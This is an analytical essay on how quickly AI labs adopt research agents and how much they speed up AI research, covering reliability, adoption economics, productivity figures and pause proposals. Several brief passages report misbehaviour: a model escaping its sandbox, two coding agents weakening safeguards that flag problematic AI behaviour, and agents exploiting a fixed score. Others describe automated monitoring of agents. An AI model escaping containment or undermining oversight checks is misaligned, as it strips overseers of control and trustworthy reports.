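A rising success rate doesn't reduce checking by much if nobody can tell which results are wrong. Narayanan's warning about reliability draws on work by his group at Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail. One of their measures was how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task:

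*consistency = average across tasks of (2p − 1)²*

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Narayanan contrasted two kinds of agent, both with 70% accuracy. The one that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks scores 1, and the one with a 70% chance of success on every task scores 0.16.

The small gains in reliability that Narayanan described varied by task, from moderate in simulated customer service to almost none in open-ended work that involved browsing the web and handling files. Recent models had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not consistently better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Reviewers could check fewer answers only if models improved at the latter.

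None of these tasks was ordinary software engineering, and labs have since released stronger models. Code also has tests, which can catch some failures the agent misses. The Princeton results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's 76%, which measures accuracy. But they suggest that a lab can't assume going from 26% to 76% lets it check proportionally less, because if the remaining failures look like successes, someone has to examine every result.

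Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person approves the work before it takes effect. Unreliability therefore does little to slow adoption, but it gives people more to review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

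Labs can automate some of the checking. At Anthropic, a copy of Claude now reads every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. The company tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That makes it useful alongside human review but a poor replacement for it. Someone still has to decide which changes need a person's attention and which checks should block a merge. Google's static-analysis team spent years on a similar problem, although a lab can have an agent build each new check in an afternoon.

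## Does competition to automate AI research shorten adoption?

Competition probably gets agents into researchers' hands sooner, because managers who fear a rival approve and pay for tools more quickly. It does far less to speed up the experimenting and checking that come afterwards. Even the effect on access is hard to demonstrate, because the companies behind the older rollouts had strong rivals too.

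### Why a delay might cost a lab more

A software company that adopts a new build system six months after its rival loses six months of savings, then works as efficiently as the rival does. An AI lab that is six months late with a research assistant could lose more, because its rival has spent those months using an assistant to build a better model, which then becomes a better assistant.

As an invented example, suppose an assistant lets a lab double the quality of its models every year, on a scale that starts at 1, and one lab adopts it six months before another. After one year the early lab is at 2 and the late one is at about 1.4, a gap of 0.6. After three years they are at 8 and about 5.7, so the gap has roughly quadrupled to 2.3. But the late lab is still exactly six months behind. It would fall further behind in time only if progress kept speeding up, or if customers and chips moved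 to the leader.

Six months would matter in this industry. Amodei has said that US frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

The labs have been open about wanting to automate their research. OpenAI's target is March 2028, and Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 prediction by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". The labs are also committing computing power to it. OpenAI's research staff already use several workdays of agent effort for each workday of their own, on chips that could otherwise serve customers.

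Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive labs to automate their work as fast as they can, even if the labs dislike the resulting loss of human oversight. This judgement comes from a workshop, and they do not measure how much faster a lab with rivals moves.

*AI hasn’t seen widespread adoption*, a forum post from November 2025, goes further, claiming that labs deliberately neglected profitable products, such as proper integration with office software, because a good enough AI programmer could later write them all almost overnight. That would explain why the labs concentrated on coding, but so would strong sales of coding agents. The post also predicts that once the labs have a competent AI programmer, profit will draw resources away from research.

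Nobody knows how strongly research gains compound. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. Toner and colleagues also describe a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but the results are too small to drive further improvement. In that case, being six months late would set a lab back much less.

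But the pressure on a lab depends on what its leaders believe, and many experts take compounding seriously. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of machines designing better machines.

### When a firm should adopt

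Economists have worked out how a rival changes the date on which a firm adopts a new technology. The basic trade-off exists even without a rival. A firm that waits gives up the gains it could already be making, but the technology gets cheaper in the meantime, and the firm earns interest on the money it hasn't spent. It should adopt when the two sides balance:

*yearly gain = (interest rate + rate at which the cost falls) × current cost*

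Suppose adoption costs 100 today, the cost falls continuously at a rate of 50% a year, and the interest rate is 10%. The firm should adopt when the yearly gain equals 0.6 times the current cost. If the tool would bring in 20 a year, the firm waits until the cost falls to 20/0.6, or about 33. Since the cost after *t* years is 100 × e^(−0.5t), the wait is ln(3)/0.5, or about 2.2 years.

Now suppose a rival will take business worth another 20 a year unless the firm adopts. Adoption is then worth 40 a year, so the firm is willing to pay about 67, and the cost falls to that level after ln(1.5)/0.5, or about 0.8 years. The threat brings adoption forward by 1.4 years. If adoption were worth 60 or more a year, the firm would adopt at once.

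The effect is smaller if the cost falls faster, because a firm with no rival would then adopt fairly soon anyway. The cost might fall faster if each new model needed much less help to fit into a lab's work. If it falls at a rate of 200% a year, doubling the gain from 20 to 40 brings adoption forward only from 1.2 years to 0.8.

Reinganum (1981), in *On the Diffusion of New Technology*, studied two identical firms that each fix an adoption date in advance. The first to adopt gains more than the second because it competes for a while against a firm that still has the old technology. The firms therefore choose different dates despite being identical. In the example, if being first is worth 40 a year and being second is worth 20, one firm adopts after 0.8 years and the other after 2.2. Competition can therefore make the first firm adopt sooner while the second still waits for the cost to fall.

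Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms watch each other and react. A firm that expects its rival to adopt after 0.8 years can adopt slightly earlier to be first, and the rival can reason the same way. With two firms, this can make the first adoption earlier and earlier, until being first is worth no more than being second. But they also found cases in which both firms wait and adopt together at a late date, which can happen when a firm that moved first would gain little before its rival copied it.

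These models cover when a firm decides to adopt a technology but leave out how long the skill to use it takes to spread among staff. Google had already decided to adopt automated coverage when it launched its system in 2012, and most of its projects still took years to start using it. A rival might have persuaded Google to launch a year earlier, but an earlier launch wouldn't have made awkward tests easier to run.

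### Earlier companies had rivals too

Ordinary competition wasn't enough to make the older rollouts fast. While its coverage system was spreading, Google was competing with Apple over phones, with Facebook over advertising, and with Amazon and Microsoft over cloud computing. Microsoft had equally strong rivals during the years it spent preparing to move Windows to Git. Because every company in the older cases faced serious competition, those cases can't show how much slower adoption would have been without it.

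One objection to the precedent is that those companies weren't competing over their programming tools. In the terms of the model, Google's gain from adopting barely depended on whether its rivals had adopted, whereas a lab's gain does depend on this if a rival's agents are helping to build the AI system that will take the lab's customers. This real difference is a reason to expect earlier adoption. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has compared otherwise similar companies under more and less of this pressure.

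Google's recent experience is a partial test. It is competing with Anthropic and OpenAI to automate AI research, yet its leaders still had to push staff to use AI coding tools. Google cited security when it barred most staff from using rival agents, but any company that sells agents also has a commercial reason to keep its staff using its own products, as Microsoft did when it withdrew Claude Code from most of its engineers. Competition makes a lab want agents quickly, but it can also keep the lab's staff from using the best one.

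### Which delays pressure can remove

Pressure shortens delays that last only because somebody hasn't made a decision. A finance department can approve a budget in a day if the chief executive asks for it. A security manager can put one access request ahead of fifty others. The last Windows teams to move to Git were waiting for a gap between deadlines, and someone senior enough could have created one.

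Competition does much less to speed up experiments. A six-week training run doesn't get shorter because a rival has started one, and researchers often need its result before they can design the next. More chips would help up to a point, but rivals and the lab's own customers want them too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because use of its Astra model had strained its computing capacity. A lab that short of chips has to divert them from customers to run more experiments, which is hard while it is competing for those customers.

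Suppose a lab needs 30 weeks to turn a new agent into better research, with 15 spent on budgets, permissions and waiting for teams to finish other work, and 15 on experiments and checks. If competitive pressure removes the first 15 weeks, the lab takes half as long. More pressure after that saves no time unless the lab starts cutting back on the checks.

A lab racing to automate AI research may well be tempted to cut back on human review. The Next Web reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. A manager can clear a review backlog by letting more changes through unread. Chan and colleagues warn that a company may forgo oversight to save time or money even when it has the people and tools to provide it. The lab would then appear to adopt the agent faster, until an unnoticed fault ruined a month of experiments.

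### Ranking staff by their AI use

Pressure to adopt can also distort measures of adoption. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta employee built an internal leaderboard ranking the company's more than 85,000 staff by token use. The leaderboard, called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model, showed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend".

The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, about 700 million each. The 281 billion attributed to the heaviest user is roughly 400 times that average. At $5 per million tokens, the month's total would have cost about $300 million, though a customer of that size probably pays less.

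Some of this was waste. According to The Decoder, some employees left agents running for hours to raise their usage numbers. Suppose ten engineers each use 50 million tokens a month on real work, and one of them also leaves an agent running until it uses another 500 million. The team then uses twice as many tokens without producing anything more.

Meta's leaders didn't set up the ranking, and it came down after The Information reported on it. But the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, publicly endorsed the thinking behind it and said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon staff worried that managers were watching their AI use, although it wasn't supposed to count in performance reviews. In *The Pulse*, Gergely describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately running up their token use because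 they treat measures of AI use as targets.

Staff could in this way inflate some of the evidence for fast uptake at labs, such as the 56-fold rise in tokens per user in OpenAI's research department. Microsoft's test for continued use, five days out of the first 14, would also be easy to pass without doing anything useful. Merged pull requests are harder to fake, because someone usually has to accept each one.

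We don't know how much padding these figures contain, but some of the use was real, since OpenAI's engineers were clearly doing real work with Codex. People may have padded their use of older tools less, since an engineer at Google had little to gain from pretending to read FindBugs warnings. If so, comparing those tools with agents will exaggerate how much faster agents have spread. Padding also takes up computing power that a lab could have used for experiments.

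### Pauses and speed limits in late 2026

By late 2026, the labs were also slowing themselves down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own account dates a pause to September, so there may have been two pauses or one long one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Nobody has shown that haste contributed to the escape, but if it did, competition ended up slowing OpenAI down.

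Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says no security incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which directly delays adoption. More than 100 technical staff, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to safety and security work.

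Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommends a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for the whole industry. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines the legislation he wants and calls stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

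| Measure | Who is behind it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model helps improve later ones | Anthropic | In force, as a voluntary experiment |
| Pretraining of the next models postponed to January | Anthropic | In force; the company may extend it |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Amodei | Proposal |
| Risk assessment before training or internal deployment | Amodei | Proposal for US law |
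| Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | OpenAI | Proposal, with no first limit named |

The wait currently in force, 14 days, is short. If a lab trains a frontier model every four months, it takes up about 12% of the time each model is the newest. A wait of 60 to 90 days would take up half to three-quarters of that time. But researchers can keep using the previous model, so the lab loses only the new model's advantage over it. Anthropic's rule also covers only capabilities research, so its lawyers and safety researchers can use the new model immediately.

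Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a waiting period for new models would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the effect is modest because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

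Their result also suggests that delays compound only slightly. The wait recurs with every new model, but the total delay is only two or three times the length of a single wait. If that is right, a lab that starts using each new model two weeks late doesn't build up a runaway delay. However, the estimate concerns when superintelligence arrives, and a lab that waited while its rivals didn't could still lose its lead and some of its customers.

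Critics think the wait is far too short to make AI safer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

OpenAI's proposal would instead have labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Staff could use any agent below the limit as soon as it was ready, so the proposal could restrict the amount of research that agents eventually do without slowing their adoption.

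Amodei's proposed risk assessments look more like the approvals and compliance checks that slowed the older rollouts, but a lab would have to repeat them for each new frontier model, whereas Microsoft needed approval for its move to Git only once. The labs also have a new motive for delay, since they are holding agents back partly because the agents have become so capable. Google's engineers ignored FindBugs because it wasn't useful enough. So even if labs are slow to adopt agents, a forecaster could be wrong to have inferred this from the history of developer tools.

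Competition makes it hard for one lab to wait alone. The Straits Times treats the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure. Anthropic has argued that a pause by a single lab would only change who leads. At a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front pushes the others to race (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

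Fudenberg and Tirole's case of late joint adoption suggests that two labs may keep an agreement to wait if each can quickly see when the other has stopped waiting, because neither then gains much by going first. Amodei wants the law to require outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. Such evaluators could make a lab's move visible to its rivals, if the labs let them report what they see soon enough for a rival to respond. OpenAI hasn't said who would check that labs keep to its limits, or what would happen to a lab that broke them.

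## The middle view: fast uptake, slower gains in research

A forecaster who holds the middle view uses two reference classes. To predict when a lab's staff will use a new agent, she looks at how quickly people switch from one AI model to the next, which takes weeks or months. To predict when the lab will get more research out of it, she looks at Google's rollout of static analysis and Microsoft's move to Git, because people at a lab still have to decide what is worth building, check what the agent produces and change how they work together.

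Uptake has already outpaced gains at some companies. In August 2026, Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, but the company didn't believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Microsoft's engineers merged only about 24% more pull requests after they adopted agents.

A lab that hasn't reorganised will get its gains late, and even after it reorganises, the gains may be small if much of its research can't go any faster. Past developer-tool rollouts are evidence about the delay, but not about the eventual size of the gains, which depends on how much of the work can be sped up.

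### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the basic point in the 1960s about adding processors to a computer. Take a project that lasts one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of it that an agent makes *s* times faster. That share now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole project takes (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up:

*S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

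Narayanan splits software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering the result, and he thinks coding was perhaps a third of the job. If agents make that third ten times faster, the job takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 0.7, of the time it used to, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would make the job only 1.5 times as fast. If agents make four-fifths of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08, or 0.28, of the time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast.

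In that second case, the part that agents can't help with used to take 20% of the time and now takes 71%, so a better coding agent adds relatively little. Making the other four-fifths a hundred times faster, instead of ten, would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping the tenfold gain and halving the time for the remaining fifth would raise it to 5.6.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic calls its own bottleneck in human code review a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

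The formula assumes that people do the same work before and after, one part at a time, but neither assumption quite holds in a lab. A researcher can read one agent's results while another agent writes code. She can also build three designs and compare them instead of spending a week arguing about which to build. That shifts time out of the slow part of the job. People also ask for much more code when it takes less effort to get, so measures of output can grow much faster than S.

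### One week of work, measured three ways

Published figures for how much AI helps at Anthropic range from about 1.5 times (Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research) to over 45 times (code per engineer).

| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 45 times | Third quarter of 2026 | Code contributed per engineer per day, against 2024 |
| 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per day by the typical engineer, against 2024 |
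| About 4 times | March 2026 | Research staff's median estimate of their output with Mythos Preview, against no AI |
| About 2 times | October 2026 | METR's estimate of how fast models are improving on well-specified tasks, against a year earlier |
| About 1.55 times | April 2026 | Greenblatt's guess at how much faster staff would have to work to do as well without AI |

A hypothetical example shows how far such numbers can diverge for the same person. Without AI, an engineer spends a 40-hour week on one project, with 10 hours going to writing 600 lines of code and 30 to planning, meeting and reading results. With agents, the coding takes one hour of her attention. She spends the nine hours saved getting agents to build dashboards and extra tests, which add 4,200 lines.

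She has merged 4,800 lines, eight times as many as before. Writing them by hand would have taken 80 hours, on top of her 30 hours of other work. So she did 110 hours' worth of work in 40, 2.75 times as fast. But without agents she would never have spent 70 hours on dashboards. If the dashboards are worth as much to the lab as 20 hours of her ordinary work, agents have made her 1.5 times as productive, though her project still took all week.

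Greenblatt calls the 2.75 "current work acceleration", meaning how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI. He calls the 1.5 "serial labor acceleration", meaning how much faster everyone would have to work, with no AI, for the company to be equally well off. He separates both from the share of work that AI does, and from "parallel labor acceleration", which measures AI's help as an equivalent number of extra staff. Having four times as many people is worth much less than having the same people work four times as fast.

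His own figures, which he holds with low confidence, are 1.55 for the serial kind across the company and 1.75 for research engineering alone.

The 45-fold figure, from Anthropic's October prospectus, is the easiest to discount, because engineers are unlikely to have become more than five times as productive between spring and summer. The two counts of code may also measure output differently, since a few people running hundreds of agents can raise the average per engineer while the typical engineer's output changes much less. Anthropic calls even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Redwood Research has guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because much of that code has very little value.

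The fourfold estimate is harder to reconcile with the middle view. Anthropic asked its staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so dashboards that nobody would otherwise have built shouldn't inflate the answers. By Amdahl's law, agents that work ten times as fast would have to do 83% of a job to make the whole job four times as fast. For a 1.55-fold speed-up, they would have to do only 39%, which is close to Narayanan's figure of a third.

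Some staff may have been thinking only of the hands-on part of their job. Others may have overestimated, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Greenblatt thinks a true fourfold gain is very unlikely, and that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5. If he came to believe the gain was fourfold, he would forecast full automation years sooner.

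### Asking the staff

METR had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic cited the survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR concluded that the survey was little evidence for this claim. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

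METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot well before AI automated all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* adds that the risk report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't made public.

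The March poll, with 130 respondents, was a separate survey, and any bias in it may run the other way. A company benefits from low answers when it is arguing that its model can't do research, and from high answers when it is describing how useful the model is. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published almost no details of the poll behind the fourfold figure, such as the wording of the question or how long people spent answering it.

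As a remedy, METR asked for a bigger sample and finer answer options, while Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift" than from a representative group who don't. His approach seems better suited to this problem, because a larger sample doesn't help if respondents interpret the question differently. But the people who have thought most about AI speeding up research may also be the most inclined to expect it.

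### From faster people to faster progress

Even a reliable figure for staff productivity would leave another step. Greenblatt models it by treating research as the product of two inputs, how fast people work (L) and how much computing power they have for experiments (C), each relative to the starting point:

*algorithmic progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45*

If both double, algorithmic progress doubles. If people work four times as fast with the same chips, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt also assumes that better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is therefore about 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast. At his own estimate of 1.55 for L, overall progress would be only about 18% faster.

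The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers labour exponents as low as 0.3 and as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold gain in labour makes AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an older forum post, gets a similar answer from different assumptions. It attributes only two-fifths of progress to software and reduces the labour gain by a quarter to account for time lost to limited computing power. If people work three times as fast, progress is 2/5 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) + 3/5 = 1.6 times as fast, compared with 1.55 times under Greenblatt's formula.

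The post defines a model's effect on labour as the effect after staff have had a reasonable time to integrate it, "e.g., 6 months". Forecasters who use this definition are therefore assuming how long integration takes, which past rollouts are supposed to help estimate. If a lab needed three years instead, several better models would arrive before it had integrated the one being rated.

We can also use Greenblatt's formula to work out from METR's October assessment of Anthropic how much faster staff would have to be working. If models are improving twice as fast and AI assistance explains 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, which would require staff to work about 4.2 times as fast. METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speed-up, which includes other labs' models, implies that staff work about twice as fast.

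Both figures exceed Greenblatt's 1.55, although agents had six months to improve between his estimate and METR's. Both also exceed what Amdahl's law allows if agents speed up only a third of the work. So if METR is even roughly right, agents now help with too much besides coding for Narayanan's third to be a good guide to AI research.

That condition is far from certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the assessment judged the doubling likely. The doubling concerns well-specified tasks, and a model can improve at those faster than at choosing a research direction. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the labs, though they give it access to models and tokens.

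The true effect could be larger than capability trends suggest. METR (2026) pointed out in July that these trends always lag, because an improvement in research appears in them only after a lab has trained a model that contains it. The models METR assessed in October partly reflect work that people did months earlier with weaker agents.

### Agent use and research at OpenAI

OpenAI's data can be used to compare uptake with results inside one research organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that before June, agents ran for less total time than the company's research staff worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, and the figure later rose to 5.7.

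The figure of 3.1 workdays measures how long agents run, not how much research they complete. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, it means 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work, summed across parallel agents and the helpers they launch.

Spending has grown even faster. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used agents modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which covers OpenAI's November follow-up, gives $2,400 and $23,000 for October. The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits the trend Emberson found for the research staff in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.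 But OpenAI cautioned that some of the increase could come from staff moving to more expensive models or from changes in how the models behave.

The agents' success rates have risen more slowly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the gains might not all come from better agents.

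| OpenAI research staff | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent use per day, median researcher | $600, mid-August | $2,400, October | 4 times in about 2 months |
| Unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23%, March | 46%, October | 2 times in 7 months |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13%, March | 35%, October | 2.7 times in 7 months |

Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. By Amdahl's law, the areas where agents are weakest limit the overall speedup most, so a project that needs both kinds of work will spend most of its human time on the second.

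Researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of it. This fits the claim that people make the decisions but doesn't prove it, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

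Some signs suggest that OpenAI has changed how it works. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions and spent the time improving its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. These changes are small, but they took months, whereas Google needed years to work out where to show its static-analysis warnings.

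The November follow-up also has a closer measure of agents' value than spending. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, agents multiply the value of each person by 100/60, or about 1.7. In Greenblatt's terms this is parallel acceleration, so the serial equivalent should be lower. Using the 30% figure for computing power in his formula gives a serial acceleration of about 1.3.

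The question was hypothetical, and researchers may have assumed that they could still use older AI tools. If so, their answers understate what AI as a whole is worth to them. Still, their answers imply a gain of well under double, even though their use of agents quadrupled in two months.

OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity. It also warns that "researcher" covers anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure builders, and that its data miss some agent use. Despite these limits, the study is good evidence for the middle view at one lab, where a forecast of research speed extrapolated from token spending would have been badly wrong.

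### How Anthropic measures automation

Anthropic used its "R&D automation index" to find that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

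Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes. A sample of ratings by people who do the work would help show how large the problem is.

The sample can also miss work that leaves no written record, so the index probably covers execution better than decision-making. If two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a line of experiments, the index won't include that decision, though it may be worth more than a month of coding.

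The share of work rated "AI leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but a measure with a threshold can jump even when the work changes gradually. Many tasks may have been just below the threshold in February and just above it in August. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work in August, so plenty of tasks were close enough to pass it.

The 26% of work that Claude leads is a weaker guide to speed than it seems. Suppose the shares are shares of people's time, and work led by Claude goes ten times as fast. If nothing else speeds up, the work as a whole goes only 1.3 times as fast. If the 64% on which Claude collaborates also goes twice as fast, the whole goes 2.2 times as fast. Most of the gain then comes from work that Claude doesn't lead, so a forecaster also needs to know how much time collaboration saves, which the 26% doesn't measure.

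### A research project run by agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude-based agents worked on an open question in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings with each other. Anthropic scored the results by how much of a performance gap they closed:

*gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

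The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, recovering half the gap would mean reaching 70%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. That is around ten times the hours two people work in a week, but ten agents running in parallel could complete those hours in a little over three days.

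This is impressive research, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents only help with typing. But it also fits Narayanan's split between deciding, executing and delivering surprisingly well. People did the deciding, since they chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Agents did the executing, better and probably more cheaply than people would have. The delivering went wrong, because the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys.

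The fixed score may explain both the success and the disappointment. Agents that can measure their progress automatically can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever scores best, including tricks that work only on small models. A human researcher with a week tries fewer things and may choose the ones she expects to hold up elsewhere. If the lab needs months to find out which results transfer, running experiments faster leaves it with more findings waiting to be checked.

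The middle view depends on how much of a lab's research resembles this project. Making training code run faster has a clear score, but finding out whether a model is honest doesn't, and neither does deciding which of twenty promising results deserves a full-scale training run.

### Could AI take over the slow parts?

One reply is that Amdahl's law holds *p*, the share of work done by agents, fixed, whereas agents keep raising it. Tasks that are bottlenecks today may be routine for them next year. If agents are ten times as fast as people, raising *p* from 80% to 95% increases the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 6.9, and at 99% it is 9.2.

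Anthropic makes a similar argument in *When AI builds itself*. It suggests that research taste, meaning the judgement of which problems matter and which results to trust, may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Anthropic adds that gains could compound even if Claude never develops good taste, because each person could steer far more work than before.

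Its main evidence is the test in which Claude's choice of next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time. But Anthropic built the test from 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, so Claude was competing against choices that had turned out badly. The judge was another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended. Every model faced the same moments, so the test does show that newer models improved on older ones, but it isn't evidence that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

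Labs have gone further in automating the checking. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems reviews what agents have done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. Another system checks agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one in every 47,000. No human team could review more than a billion agent decisions in a month, so Anthropic couldn't have used agents on this scale if it had insisted on human review.

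That removes a bottleneck, but it requires trust in the automatic checks. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Such a finding gives a lab good reason to put people back into the process. Each new part of research that a lab hands to agents may need its own period of trial and error, as with Google's static-analysis checks, even if the periods get shorter.

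### Computing power and waiting for results

The counterargument is that some of the slow parts, such as waiting for chips or for an experiment to finish, aren't human work. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

How much this limits progress depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Greenblatt's formula assumes that it can, at a diminishing rate. Each tenfold increase in labour makes algorithmic progress about 3.5 times faster, without end. Economists have a more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which one input can replace another less easily:

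*progress = (a × L^r + (1 − a) × C^r)^(1/r)*

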